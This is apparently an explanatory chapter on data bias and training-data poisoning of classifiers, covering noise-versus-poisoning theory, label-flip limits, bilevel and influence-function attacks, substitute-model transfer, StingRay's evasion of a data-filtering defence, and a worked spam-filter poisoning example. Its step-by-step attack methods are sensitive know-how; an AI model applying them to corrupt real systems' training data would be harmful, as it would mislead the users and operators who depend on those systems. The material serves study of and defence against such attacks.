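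*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares PredPol's method with the hot spots policing it replaces, which sends officers to areas with a high density of past crimes. The study simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight combinations of crime type, officer numbers and reporting. PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in average police share in five. But its distribution of officers across neighbourhoods became less equal over time in all eight.

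The direction of the bias also varied. PredPol's method shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only records of aggravated assault, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all recorded crimes. This is good evidence that a result from Oakland does not necessarily hold for another city or type of crime. It is weaker evidence about Baltimore, because the simulation treated the police database as a complete list of crimes and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate.

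In a field trial, Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests on days when an algorithm chose the hotspots with arrests on days when human analysts did, and found no significant racial difference. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use of the algorithm. The trial also used the analysts' choices as its baseline, so it could not detect a bias that the analysts and the algorithm shared.

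### How bias differs from an attack

Dataset bias can do as much damage as an adversary, since a firm that loses its invoices is harmed whether or not anyone intended it. But bias has no target, whereas an adversary would look for the word whose loss hurts the firm most. The office's mail made "invoice" look suspicious because of the office's line of business, and would have done so whether or not the firm depended on invoices.

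Unintended bias also doesn't adapt when the designer corrects it. Once the firm knows the true frequency of "invoice", it can apply the same correction to every later batch from the office. A feedback loop is harder to correct because it can undo a single cleaning of the records, but it follows a fixed rule, so a fixed rule for discarding records can offset it. An adversary who learned of either correction could change the data to get around it.

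A harder case is a data supplier who knows about a bias and leaves it in to save money. Suppose a company sells the office's mail to the firm as typical business mail, knowing that it contains too few invoices, because more varied mail would cost more to collect. The supplier is being dishonest, but it gains nothing from the filter's mistakes and has no reason to interfere if the firm corrects the word's frequency. The gap in the data is therefore still dataset bias, although the sale may well be fraud.

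Suppose the supplier also runs a paid service for delivering invoices, and gains customers whenever ordinary invoices end up in the junk folder. It sells the same emails as before, but now it leaves out the varied mail in order to cause the error. This makes it an adversary, even though it has added nothing to the data and every label is correct. If the firm corrects the error with "invoice", the supplier can profit by making "payment" rare in the next batch.

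One supplier benefits from the error itself, while the other benefits only from the data being cheap. A company that began by saving money may later notice that the filter's mistakes bring in business and start to protect those mistakes. The firm would then be facing an adversary, even though no email in the dataset had changed.

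## Errors chosen by an adversary

How much more damage an adversary can do than random errors depends on what they control. An adversary who can change labels only on the emails they happen to handle can usually do little more harm than random errors would. One who can write training emails, or choose which labels to change, needs far fewer emails to do the same harm.

### Two criteria for poisoning

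Diochnos uses two criteria to separate poisoning from noise. In poisoning, the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, up to a number fixed in advance. In noise, a random process determines whether each example is exposed to tampering as it arises, and nobody sets a total. In random classification noise, an exposed example's label always flips, but in other noise models an adversary may do anything to the example.

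Noise in this sense can therefore involve a malicious person. Suppose a dishonest clerk handles the one in twenty incoming emails that happen to arrive during their shift, and relabels them as they please. By Diochnos's criteria this is noise, but it would be poisoning if the clerk could search an archive of 10,000 emails and choose which 500 to relabel.

Being able to choose which emails to relabel matters more than how many the clerk can relabel. If the clerk has a 5% chance of handling each of 10,000 emails, they get between about 457 and 543 of them in 95% of cases, which is close to a fixed budget of 500. The archive hardly increases that number, but it lets the clerk take all 500 from one customer.

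Older theory did not separate deliberate errors from accidental ones. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, built on a model that Valiant proposed in 1985. In this model, each example has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary, who has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the current state of the learning program. Yet the errors Kearns and Li had in mind were mostly innocent, such as those caused by an occasionally faulty teacher, unreliable communication equipment or a hardware fault. They assumed an adversary to avoid assuming anything about the form of the errors, since a guarantee against the worst possible errors covers all the others.

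They also considered a stronger adversary who may modify a fixed fraction of the sample in any way, and suggested that this models equipment that fails repeatedly for a short time. By Diochnos's criteria, this version is poisoning even if faulty equipment causes the errors.

Terminology still varies. In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002), the adversary sees the whole sample before deciding what to corrupt. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the framework for guarantees like Angluin and Laird's. Diochnos counts this "nasty noise" as poisoning, but *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the older name and divides noise into benign and adversarial kinds. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) treats Valiant's malicious noise as a model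 of poisoning in which the adversary only wants to raise the overall error rate. Anyone comparing tolerable error rates across these papers has to check what each adversary may choose, because the names don't indicate it.

### The limit when the adversary can write examples

Suppose 95% of the firm's email is order confirmations, which everyone agrees are legitimate, and the other 5% is payment reminders. The filter has two candidate rules. Both accept confirmations, but one also accepts reminders and the other junks them. One of the rules is right, and the firm wants an error rate below 5%, so the filter must get reminders right.

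Now an adversary gets to replace each training email with probability η. They always submit a payment reminder with the wrong label. If ε is the share of reminders in honest mail, the training set contains

- confirmations with the correct label, with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε)
- reminders with the correct label, with probability (1 − η)ε
- reminders with the wrong label, with probability η

Reminders carry each label equally often when (1 − η)ε = η, which gives

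η = ε / (1 + ε)

For ε = 5% this is about 4.8%. Among 1,000 honest emails, 50 are reminders, so the adversary needs 50 false ones to balance them, or 50 out of a total of 1,050.

| What the firm sees in 1,050 training emails | If reminders are really legitimate | If reminders are really spam |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmations labelled "legitimate" | 950 honest | 950 honest |
| Reminders labelled "legitimate" | 50 honest | 50 planted |
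| Reminders labelled "spam" | 50 planted | 50 honest |

The firm sees the same counts, 950, 50 and 50, in both cases. A learner that picks the accepting rule 98% of the time when reminders are legitimate will also pick it 98% of the time when they are spam, and will then be wrong. Collecting more email only makes the tie more exact. An adversary who controls more than 4.8% of the examples can keep the tie by supplying honest emails for the surplus. Therefore, no learner can guarantee an error below ε when the rate of malicious noise is ε/(1 + ε) or higher.

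This proof is Diochnos's version of one by Kearns and Li. Their original was for a learner that draws positive and negative examples from separate sources, and it uses four kinds of input instead of two. Diochnos's version requires only two candidate rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, which almost any useful set of rules contains. The proof describes a worst case, because real mail may not contain a kind of message that the rules disagree on and that makes up exactly the right share of the total.

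The proof also uses very little of the power that the model gives the adversary, who never looks at the learning program's state or computes anything difficult. The adversary only has to know the correct label for payment reminders and keep submitting the opposite.

The argument depends on the filter always giving the same answer to the same kind of email. A rule that tossed a fair coin for every reminder would get half of them wrong, or 2.5% of all mail, and meet the firm's target. The disputed kind has to make up 2ε of the mail to defeat such rules, and balancing it takes a noise rate of 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or about 9.1% for a 5% target. Kearns and Li remark that all their results also hold for rules that toss coins, but their construction for this theorem doesn't work for those rules.

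### How much damage the limit implies

At 1% malicious noise, the theorem rules out only error targets of about 1% or lower. Kearns and Li also proved an upper limit on the error when the set of candidate rules is finite and contains the right one. If the noise rate is below ε/4, a rule that disagrees with close to the fewest possible examples in a large enough sample will very probably have an error below ε. An adversary who controls 1% of the examples can then force an error of roughly 4% at most.

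The attackers who made SpamBayes useless controlled 1% of its training messages. The theorem does not explain such a collapse, so much of it must have come from how SpamBayes learned from its mail. The learning method that the guarantee covers can't readily replace the one SpamBayes used, though, because there may be no perfect rule for classifying email, and finding the rule that disagrees least with the training data can take far too long.

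The amount of data needed also grows steeply as the noise rate approaches the limit. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, 1999) proves that a learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where Δ is the gap between the noise rate and the limit ε/(1 + ε), and d measures how rich the set of candidate rules is. For a target error of 5%, the first term is 500 when the noise rate is one percentage point below the limit, and 50,000 when it is a tenth of a point below.

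A learner that sees only one class tolerates much less noise. Suppose a filter trains on spam alone and considers only rules of the form "spam if it contains all of these words". Kearns and Li showed that with n possible words and a target error rate of ε, the filter cannot succeed with high probability once the noise rate reaches ε/(n − 1). For a 5% target and 101 words, that is 0.05%. The adversary only has to match the frequency of one of a hundred rare kinds of email. The same limit holds for random label errors, so the weakness comes from the missing class rather than from malice.

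### The limit when the adversary can change only labels

Suppose the adversary can no longer write emails. Chance still exposes each training email with probability η, but the adversary can only change its label or leave it alone. If η is 4.8%, chance exposes about 2.4 of the 50 reminders in 1,000 honest emails. Even if the adversary flips all of their labels, about 47.6 reminders keep the correct label, and the filter easily learns the right rule. The adversary could force a tie before only because they could write reminders themselves.

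A theorem that Diochnos credits to Sloan makes this general. It assumes that

- the set of candidate rules is finite and contains the correct one
- the learner picks a rule with the fewest disagreements
- the adversary can change only labels
- chance exposes each example with the same probability, and the learner knows a bound on that probability that is below one half.

Under these conditions, a sample large enough for random classification noise is also large enough against the adversary. So the 2,303 examples that were enough for the customs official at a noise rate of 25% are still enough if a smuggler decides what to do with each exposed label.

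The proof starts from a sample in which every exposed label has flipped, as in random noise. If the sample is large enough, the correct rule very probably has fewer disagreements with it than any bad rule does. The adversary can change this sample only by restoring some labels to their correct values. Each restored label removes one disagreement from the correct rule. If a bad rule also gave the correct answer for that email, it loses one too, and the correct rule's lead stays the same. If the bad rule gave the wrong answer, it gains one, and the lead grows by two. The adversary therefore cannot shrink the lead, and does best by flipping every exposed label, as random noise does. Diochnos calls the name "malicious" a bit paradoxical here, since a sample from this adversary generally contains fewer wrong labels than one from random noise at the same rate.

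If no candidate rule is perfect, an adversary can make the firm pick the worse one. Take the earlier choice between a rule that is wrong on 4% of all mail, all sales pitches, and one that is wrong on 10%, all newsletters. Random label flips at a rate of 40% shrink every difference to a fifth, so the first rule appears 0.8 percentage points worse than a perfect one and the second 2 points worse. The firm still picks the better rule. An adversary with the same 40% chance of controlling each email's label can leave the sales pitches alone and flip every newsletter label they control. The first rule then appears 4 points worse than a perfect one and the second still 2 points worse, so the firm picks the second, however much mail it collects.

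Malice alone therefore adds little harm. When a perfect rule is available and chance decides which examples the adversary can alter, a hostile labeller does no more harm than random labelling errors. The damage comes from the freedom to choose what to plant or where to put the errors. Even the newsletter attack works only because the adversary can concentrate label flips on one kind of mail.

### Choosing where the errors go

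An adversary who can choose which labels to change does not need to write any emails. In the payment reminder example, they can flip the labels on 25 of the 50 reminders, which changes only 2.5% of the 1,000 emails. Half the reminders are then labeled "spam" and half "legitimate", whichever label is correct, so the filter's classification of reminders is no better than chance. Removing all 50 reminders would have the same effect, but would take twice as many changes.

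Diochnos builds an example in which such flips force the learner into the wrong answer instead of just producing a tie. The adversary takes a region that contains a share ε of all cases and flips just over half of the labels there, which is a little over ε/2 of the data. A learner that goes by the majority in that region will then get all of it wrong.

Suppose a filter checks each email for ten features, and all 1,024 combinations are equally common. The correct label depends only on how many of the ten features are present, and the learner considers only rules that depend on that count. A rule may give any answer for each count, so a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements takes a majority vote among the emails with the same count. In a typical sample of 10,240 emails, 100 have exactly one feature and 450 have exactly two. The adversary flips just over half the labels in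 each of these groups, 51 in the first and 226 in the second.

These 277 flips, 2.7% of the data, reverse both votes. The filter then misclassifies every future email with one or two features, which together make up 5.4% of all mail. If the same 277 flips were spread at random across the sample, only about 15 would fall in these two groups, and neither vote would change.

The group sizes vary from sample to sample, so the adversary needs a small reserve. An adversary who can corrupt 3% of the labels, or 307, succeeds in more than 99% of samples of this size. Group sizes are more predictable in a larger sample, so a smaller reserve is enough. Diochnos's general result requires many features, so that no single count covers much of the mail. The adversary can then assemble a region only slightly larger than ε and corrupt only slightly more than ε/2 of the labels.

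The example depends on how flexible the candidate rules are. Suppose that the correct rule is "spam if at least five features are present", and the filter considers only rules with a single cut-off. The 277 flips would now have no effect, because no cut-off can reject emails with one or two features while accepting those with three or four. To move the cut-off from five to four, the adversary would have to flip the labels of more than half of the emails with exactly four features, which is just over 10% of all the data. Barreno and colleagues described this trade-off: a filter restricted to cut-offs is harder to mislead, but it cannot learn the correct rule if that rule is not a cut-off.

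For an error target of 5%, the adversary's powers compare as follows. The first two rows assume enough data and a perfect candidate rule.

| Who determines which examples the adversary can touch | What the adversary can do to them | Share of examples that defeats the target |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing, since every exposed label flips | None below 50% |
| Chance | Flip the label or leave it | None below 50% |
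| Chance | Replace the whole example | About 4.8% |
| The adversary | Flip the label | A little over 2.5% |

These figures all measure the overall error rate. An adversary who wants only one particular email to be misclassified faces different limits, which depend on how much the good candidate rules disagree about that email.

### A careless labeller, a vandal and a rival

Three borderline cases have some but not all of the features that an attack might seem to require: an intention to harm, knowledge of the system, and a choice of which data to corrupt.

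A labeller who cannot read Portuguese might mark 60% of a firm's Portuguese emails as spam because they look odd to him. If 500 of the firm's 10,000 training emails are in Portuguese, all of them legitimate, he produces 300 wrong labels. A filter that uses language as a feature will then learn to mark Portuguese mail as spam. An adversary who wanted that outcome could have flipped the same 300 labels.

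But the labeller has no aim in making these errors, and he would stop if someone translated the emails for him. Diochnos observes that sources such as crowdsourced labels can be both noisy and systematically biased, usually without an adversary choosing the errors. This is dataset bias. If the labeller had spread his 300 mistakes evenly across all the mail, only about 15 would have fallen on Portuguese emails and the filter would have worked fine. His errors therefore did damage because they followed a pattern, but that is not enough to make them an attack.

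The vandal, unlike the labeller, wants to ruin the filter. She gets into the archive and flips 300 of the 10,000 labels without looking at them. She could have chosen which labels to flip but didn't, so the result is random noise at a rate of 3%, which the firm can offset with about 13% more data.

It is still reasonable to call this an attack. Diochnos's criteria concern what an adversary is able to do, and the vandal could have picked any 300 labels. A firm that planned only for blind vandals would be unprepared for an intruder who read the emails first. Blind flipping can also do serious damage if the vandal's access is narrow. If she can reach only the Portuguese office's archive and flips 300 of its 500 labels at random, the filter junks Portuguese mail, just as it did with the careless labeller. She doesn't need to know anything about the filter, because her limited access concentrates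 the errors in Portuguese mail.

Like the supplier with the invoice delivery service, the rival gains customers when the firm's invoices go missing. He misleads the firm's spam filter without lying, by submitting 23 genuine, correctly labelled spam emails that all contain the word "invoice". Together with the firm's original sample, 25 of 123 spam emails now contain the word, or 20.3%, compared with 20% of legitimate emails. With equal prior odds, the filter now gives an email containing "invoice" a 50.4% chance of being spam, up from 9%, and sends it to the junk folder.

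This meets both of Diochnos's criteria for poisoning, because the rival chooses what to submit and can submit only a limited amount. It is clean-label poisoning because every label is true. Balcan and colleagues cite two experimental studies from 2018 in which attackers added only correctly labelled data and still caused errors on cases they had chosen.

Some learners are harder to mislead with true examples than with false ones. If one of the candidate rules is perfect, no true example can count against it, and a learner that has seen enough honest emails will already have ruled out every rule with a high error. The rival can then only influence the choice among rules that are accurate overall, though that might still be enough to get one particular email misclassified. The one-word filter is more exposed because it has no perfect rule and takes its probabilities directly from the counts.

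An honest customer who happens to receive a lot of invoice scams might report the same 23 emails. The filter would learn the same thing and lose the same invoices, but nobody would have attacked it. The rival is an attacker because he picked the emails for the error they would cause. His knowledge made the choice efficient, since 23 spam emails about watches would have made "invoice" look even less like a sign of spam, but he would still have been an attacker if he had found the word by luck. The firm can't tell from the 23 emails alone which of the two people reported them. It would have to learn what other spam that person had received and chosen not to report.

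## What the adversary needs to know

The rival could make "invoice" look suspicious with 23 genuine spam emails because the firm's filter used that word, had learned from only 200 emails, and took its probabilities straight from the counts. If the firm had trained the filter on 10,000 emails of each class in the same proportions, the 23 emails would have raised the spam probability for "invoice" from 9% to only 10%. An adversary who doesn't know such facts usually has to plant more data, and may wrongly believe the attack will work.

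### A classifier that compares averages

A classifier might measure one number for each input and assign the input to the class whose average is nearer. If it learns from 100 points at 2, labelled A, and 100 points at 8, labelled B, the boundary lies at 5, halfway between the two averages.

Random errors that fall evenly on both classes do not move the boundary. If 10 points in each class get the other label by chance, A's average rises to 2.6 and B's falls to 7.4, so the boundary stays at 5.

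Ten planted points at 10, all labelled A, have a larger effect than those 20 wrong labels. They raise A's average to about 2.7 and leave B's at 8, which moves the boundary to about 5.4. The classifier still gets every 2 and every 8 right, but it would now misclassify a B that measured 5.2.

If the values have no upper limit, a single point is enough. One point at 1,000, labelled A, raises A's average to about 11.9. A true A at 2 is then 6 away from B's average and almost 10 from A's, so the classifier assigns every true A to B. Any planted value above 608 would have the same effect.

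If the system accepts only values from 0 to 10, that result takes 301 planted points at 10. But an adversary who works through the arithmetic will find that attacking both averages takes fewer. With 61 points at 10 labelled A and 61 points at 0 labelled B, A's average ends up just above B's, and the classifier gets every A and every B wrong.

### What each kind of knowledge adds

Some attacks on language models require little knowledge of how operators train the models. Against the averaging classifier, one wrong belief can make an attack fail. For example, the adversary might plant the single point at 1,000 but be mistaken about one aspect of the system.

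| What the adversary is wrong about | How the system really works | Effect of the planted point |
|---|---|---|
| Features | It measures something else, on which the planted item scores an ordinary 2 | None |
| Training data | Class A has 1,000 points instead of 100 | The boundary moves only to about 5.5 |
| Learning algorithm | It copies the label of the nearest training point | Only inputs above 504 change class |
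| Defences | It discards values above 10 before training | None |

An adversary who knows the features knows what to change. According to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018), security companies often keep some features secret to protect their products, while the type of algorithm may be public. A malware detector might combine the system calls a program makes, which anyone can observe, with a reputation score that only the company can see.

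Knowing the training data mainly helps the adversary work out how many points to plant and where. The algorithm and its objective determine how the system will respond to them. For example, the point at 1,000 would not affect a classifier that compared medians instead of averages.

An adversary who knows the defences can choose examples that will get past them. If the system discards values above 10, the adversary plants points at 10. Suciu and colleagues designed an attack to evade an existing defence that removes any training example that noticeably lowers accuracy by itself. The attack spreads the harm over many examples and drops any that would stand out. In a test on 97 successful attacks against a malware detector, the defence detected none of the planted examples.

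Researchers divide up this knowledge in slightly different ways. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, list the training data, the features, the algorithm with its objective, and the parameters the system has learned. An adversary who knows the first three can usually find the parameters by repeating the training. Cinà and colleagues add the inputs that the adversary wants the system to misclassify, since an attack designed for one photograph may fail on another of the same object.

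A white-box attack assumes that the adversary knows everything about the system. The term "black-box" is less precise. Demontis and colleagues use it for an adversary who knows the features but not the training data or the type of classifier. Suciu and colleagues cite work in which the adversary has only the raw data from which the system extracts its features.

Suciu and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from what they call leverage, the set of features that the adversary can change. An adversary may know that a system relies on a company's size but be unable to change that size.

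### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The adversary who planted 61 points at each end had to predict how the classifier would respond. In general, this means solving one optimisation problem inside another, which researchers call a bilevel problem:

choose P to maximise L(V, w\*)

where w\* is the w that minimises ℒ(D ∪ P, w)

P stands for the planted data and D for the clean training data. The learner picks the parameters w\* that minimise its objective ℒ on D and P combined. The adversary measures the resulting harm with a loss L on V, a set of clean examples that resemble the cases the system will handle later.

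Because w\* changes whenever P does, the adversary would have to retrain the system to test each possible planted point. If the objective is smooth, the adversary can instead calculate how a small change in one planted point x would move w\*, then shift x in the direction that does the most harm.

This calculation relies on the fact that training ends where the slope of the objective is zero. When x moves slightly, the parameters have to move to a place where the slope is zero again. For a single parameter, that gives

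dw\*/dx = −(∂²ℒ/∂w∂x) / (∂²ℒ/∂w²)

The averaging classifier can be used to check the formula. A class average is the number a that minimises the sum of squared distances Σ(xᵢ − a)². With 101 points labelled A, the numerator is −2 and the denominator is 2 × 101 = 202, so da/dx is 1/101. The boundary moves half as far as the average, by 1/202 for each unit that x moves. Shifting the planted point from 2 to 1,000 moves the boundary by 998/202, from 5 to about 9.9. Calculating the boundary directly from the averages gives the same result.

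In this example the derivative is the same everywhere, so the adversary can calculate the whole shift at once. For most systems the derivative changes as the planted point moves, so the adversary has to take many small steps and recompute the learner's response after each one. The search may also end at a point that is more harmful than its neighbours but far from the most harmful choice.

### The attack on support vector machines

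Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) developed an early version of this method in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for a boundary with a wide margin between two classes, and pays a penalty for each training point that falls inside the margin or on the wrong side. Their attack works as follows:

1. Copy an example from one class and give it the other class's label.
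2. Train the SVM with this example added.
3. Calculate how a small change in each feature of the planted example would affect the loss on a clean validation set.
4. Change the features by a small step in the direction that increases the loss fastest.
5. Update the SVM and repeat until the loss stops rising noticeably.

The experiments used pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 784 pixel values as features. Each SVM learned from 100 images, and the adversary used another 500 for validation. In the runs shown in the paper, one planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

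Each run began with an ordinary wrong label, which alone accounted for the error after the first step. The optimisation then raised the error much further. It also changed the picture visibly, for example by straightening the lower part of a 7 so that it looked more like a 1.

The planted image made up only about 1% of the training set, but its influence was not limited to 1%, because an SVM's penalty grows with the distance by which an example misses the margin. A single extreme example can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones, whereas it could add at most one error if the objective only counted errors. For an SVM with a straight boundary, the possible harm has no upper limit, as with the point at 1,000, so Biggio and colleagues had to keep the planted example from moving too far from the real data.

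The adversary in these tests knew the algorithm and every training image. Biggio and colleagues call it generally unrealistic to assume knowledge of the training images, and suggest that a real adversary could use similar data instead. The small training set also matters, because one image among 100 has far more weight than one among a million. In further tests with several planted images, the error rose steadily with their share of the training set, but the results varied a lot from one random sample to the next.

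### Influence functions

The adversary can also start from images already in the training set and look for the ones that would affect a particular prediction most. Influence functions estimate this effect without retraining the model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets and simple models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to larger ones.

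If a training example z gets slightly more weight, the loss on a test example t changes at the rate

influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the slope of the loss on z as the parameters change. It tends to be large when the model fits z badly. H is the curvature of the average loss over the training set, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. An example therefore has a large influence if the model fits it badly, if the average loss rises only slowly as the parameters move, and if the resulting change in the parameters affects the test example.

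A similar formula gives the effect of altering z instead of reweighting it. Koh and Liang used it to attack an image classifier that told dogs from fish. They took a large pretrained network and retrained only its last layer, on 900 pictures of each animal. The resulting classifier labeled 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. For each of those 591, they looked for tiny changes to the training pictures that would make the classifier get that picture wrong.

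| Training pictures altered, out of 1,800 | Share of the 591 test pictures misclassified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | All but one picture |

The errors on 57% of the test pictures came from separate attacks, each with one target picture and its own altered training set. Koh and Liang also tried to cause several errors at once, and by altering a single training picture they got the classifier to misclassify 16 of 30 pictures of Koh's dog. That training picture was unusually easy to exploit because it showed both a dog and a fish and was the one the model classified with the least confidence.

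The altered pictures kept their correct labels, and the changes were too small to see. Each altered picture's pixel values rounded to the same whole numbers as the original's, so the two had the same 8-bit representation. Saving an altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the change. The adversary would have to supply the pictures in a more precise format, or break into the system after it had loaded them.

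Koh and Liang point out that for continuous data their attack is mathematically equivalent to the one on SVMs. The adversary needs the same knowledge for both, because H depends on the whole training set and the slopes depend on the model's parameters. They expected such attacks to become harder as the training set grows.

Influence estimates are designed for small changes and become less accurate when an adversary controls a large group of examples. Suppose class A in the averaging classifier contains 100 honest points at 2 and 100 planted ones at 10. Removing all the planted points would lower A's average from 6 to 2. The estimated fall from removing each one is 0.02, so the 100 estimates add up to only 2, half the real fall of 4. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) proposed a correction that accounts for interactions within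 a group. For linear models, it brought the estimates closer to the true effects.

### Attacking through a substitute

An adversary who cannot see the system can build a substitute for it. They collect similar data, train their own model, design the attack against that model, and hope it also works on the real one. If it does, researchers say the attack transfers.

Demontis and colleagues worked out what transfer depends on. Suppose the adversary moves a planted point a short distance in the direction that most increases the substitute's loss. To a first approximation, the loss of the real system then rises by

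distance × G × cos θ

where G is the steepest rate at which moving the point could increase the real system's loss, and θ is the angle between the best direction for the substitute and the best one for the real system. If the two directions coincide, the adversary loses nothing by working on a substitute. At an angle of 60° they get half the damage, and at 90° none. Beyond 90°, the planted point makes the real system slightly better.

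In experiments on handwritten 8s and 9s, Demontis and colleagues trained models on 500 images and added up to 125 planted ones, or 20% of the enlarged training set. The adversary knew that pixels were the features but had neither the training images nor the model, so it used a substitute model. The best substitutes were generally about as complex as the real system, meaning they could fit their training data about as closely. Knowing how strongly the designers penalised complexity therefore helps even an adversary who knows nothing else about the training. However, fairly simple substitutes seemed to work better against some linear models, and in a smaller test on photographs of faces the substitute's complexity made no clear difference.

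Suciu and colleagues kept the features secret from the adversary in some of their tests, which led to very different results. Their attack, StingRay, tries to get one chosen input misclassified. One of its targets was a copy of Drebin, an SVM that detects malicious Android apps from 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks for permission to read the user's contacts. To get a malicious app accepted, the adversary takes harmless apps that resemble it and adds about ten of the malicious app's features to each one. They then test the attack on a substitute detector, and submit the altered apps as training examples only if the substitute accepts the malicious app.

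The adversary does not choose the labels, so the altered apps have to look harmless to whoever assigns them. Suciu and colleagues checked this with VirusTotal. Of 11,847 altered apps whose originals VirusTotal had classified as harmless, 89% were still classified as harmless.

The experiment included 1,717 attacks on the detector at each level of knowledge. The planted apps could make up at most 0.5% of the training set.

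| What the adversary lacked | Success rate on the substitute | Success rate on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| 80% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| 40% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| The exact training method | 42% | 33% |
| The SVM's settings | 38% | 35% |
| 90% of the training apps | 69% | 27% |
| All the training apps, but had 8,514 similar ones | 53% | 21% |
| All the training apps, but had 43,865 similar ones | 36% | 29% |

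Hiding features protected the detector best, and hiding the algorithm protected it least. Hiding features also made the adversary overconfident. When the adversary knew only a fifth of the features, its substitute detector was so unlike the real one that it expected to succeed in 79% of attacks but succeeded in 3%.

Secrecy protected an image classifier much less than it protected a malware detector. When the adversary had full knowledge, StingRay made the classifier mislabel 70% of the chosen pictures. With partial knowledge, the rate stayed between 62% and 71%, even when the adversary could not see the edges of the pictures. A picture without its edges still shows most of the object, whereas a malware detector without most of its features loses most of its evidence.

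More data did not always help the adversary either. In two tests where the adversary's pictures only partly overlapped with the classifier's training set, the adversary did worse with 50,000 pictures than with 45,000. Suciu and colleagues suggest that with more pictures, the adversary was more likely to build the attack on ones the real classifier had never seen.

The image test also gave the adversary unusual control. They could insert pictures directly into the small batches used to update the classifier, rather than just add them to a large collection, so at least one picture in eight was theirs. The 70% may therefore overstate what someone could achieve by uploading pictures to a website.

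### Why informed adversaries often fail

Even when the attacker had full knowledge, StingRay failed against half of its targets in the malware detector. Suciu and colleagues also tried it on two other systems. One predicts whether an organisation will suffer a data breach, using records of network problems and malicious activity. The other predicts which software flaws attackers will exploit, using tweets and public databases.

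| System | Type of classifier | Average number of planted or altered examples | Success rate with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Neural network | 16 | 70% |
| Malware detector | SVM | 77 | 50% |
| Data breach predictor | Random forest, a set of decision trees that vote | 18 | 34% |
| Exploit predictor | SVM | 7 | 6% |

The failures had different causes. Most failed attacks on the malware detector ran out of planted apps, which suggests that some targets were too far from the boundary. The exploit predictor resisted attack because the adversary could post tweets but couldn't edit the databases. What the adversary could change mattered just as much for the breach predictor, where attacks succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario and 5% in another that let the adversary alter fewer features.

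All these attacks aimed to cause one chosen error. Demontis and colleagues consider it much harder to make a system worse in general, at least through a substitute model, because the adversary has to change the system's answers on most inputs. In their experiments, random forests were quite robust to poisoning, as were neural networks when the planted images were made using simple linear substitutes. The researchers suggest that such flexible models can fit a few odd examples without changing how they classify the rest.

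This is only indirect evidence that neural networks are safe, because nobody had designed those planted images to harm a neural network. Demontis and colleagues called designing an efficient attack of that kind an open problem. The two-level calculation takes a great deal of computation for a model with many parameters. Such a model's objective also has many low points instead of one, so it is hard to predict where training will end.

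Even for simpler models, full knowledge doesn't guarantee that an adversary can find the best attack. Cinà and colleagues note that choosing the most harmful set of labels to flip is an NP-hard problem, and that a simple rule of thumb can work well against linear classifiers with much less computation than the gradient method. Demontis and colleagues treat the damage from a white-box attack as an upper limit on what an adversary could do, but in some of their tests an attack designed on a substitute did more damage than one designed on the real system. This was apparently because the substitute was smoother, which made a good attack easier to find. A failed white-box attack is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure.

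In their survey, Cinà and colleagues describe two methods of degrading deep neural networks by altering training pictures slightly without changing their labels. Both require the adversary to alter a large share of the training set. They call this a very demanding condition, since few outsiders could control so much of a dataset collected from many sources. They conclude that it is still unclear whether such attacks can do significant damage to deep networks in practice.

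We can't infer much about large modern systems from the SVM that a single planted image damaged, because it had few training images and its adversary knew all of them. Demontis and colleagues found that, for a given learning algorithm, versions with a stronger penalty on complexity were less vulnerable to poisoning.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, point out that a deep network can memorise planted examples while its performance on ordinary inputs hardly changes. This flexibility makes it hard to make the network fail everywhere, but it can help an adversary who wants one hidden error and no other sign that anything is wrong.

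## Planting a false association in a classifier

An adversary who wants the small firm to lose its invoices can do it by sending more spam. Suppose they send 50 spam emails that all contain the word "invoice", and the recipient correctly marks every one as spam. The firm's 200 training emails become 250:

| | Contains "invoice" | Does not contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 20 | 80 | 100 |
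| Spam | 52 | 98 | 150 |

With equal prior odds, the filter now calculates

P(spam | "invoice") = (52/150) / (52/150 + 20/100) = 0.347 / 0.547 ≈ 63%

The probability was 9% before the attack. The filter now sends legitimate invoices to the junk folder, even though every label is correct. Flipping 50 labels at random raised the probability to only about 30% and changed none of the filter's classifications, because few of the relabeled emails contained the word, whereas all 50 planted emails did.

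The attack also reverses how the filter classifies emails without "invoice". The filter used to estimate a 55% chance that such an email was spam. It now estimates 45%, so it lets these emails through, and they include nearly all ordinary spam.

Still, poisoning a single word has a limited effect. If the adversary sent 200 emails instead of 50, the spam probability for "invoice" would rise to 77%, and no number of emails could push it above 83%, because a fifth of legitimate emails also contain the word. A practical filter is harder to mislead because it combines many words, so the adversary has to shift the odds for many of them at once. After the 50 emails, "invoice" multiplies the odds of spam by about 1.7. If the other words in a legitimate invoice put the odds at 20 to 1 against spam, the email still gets through, with a spam probability of 8%.

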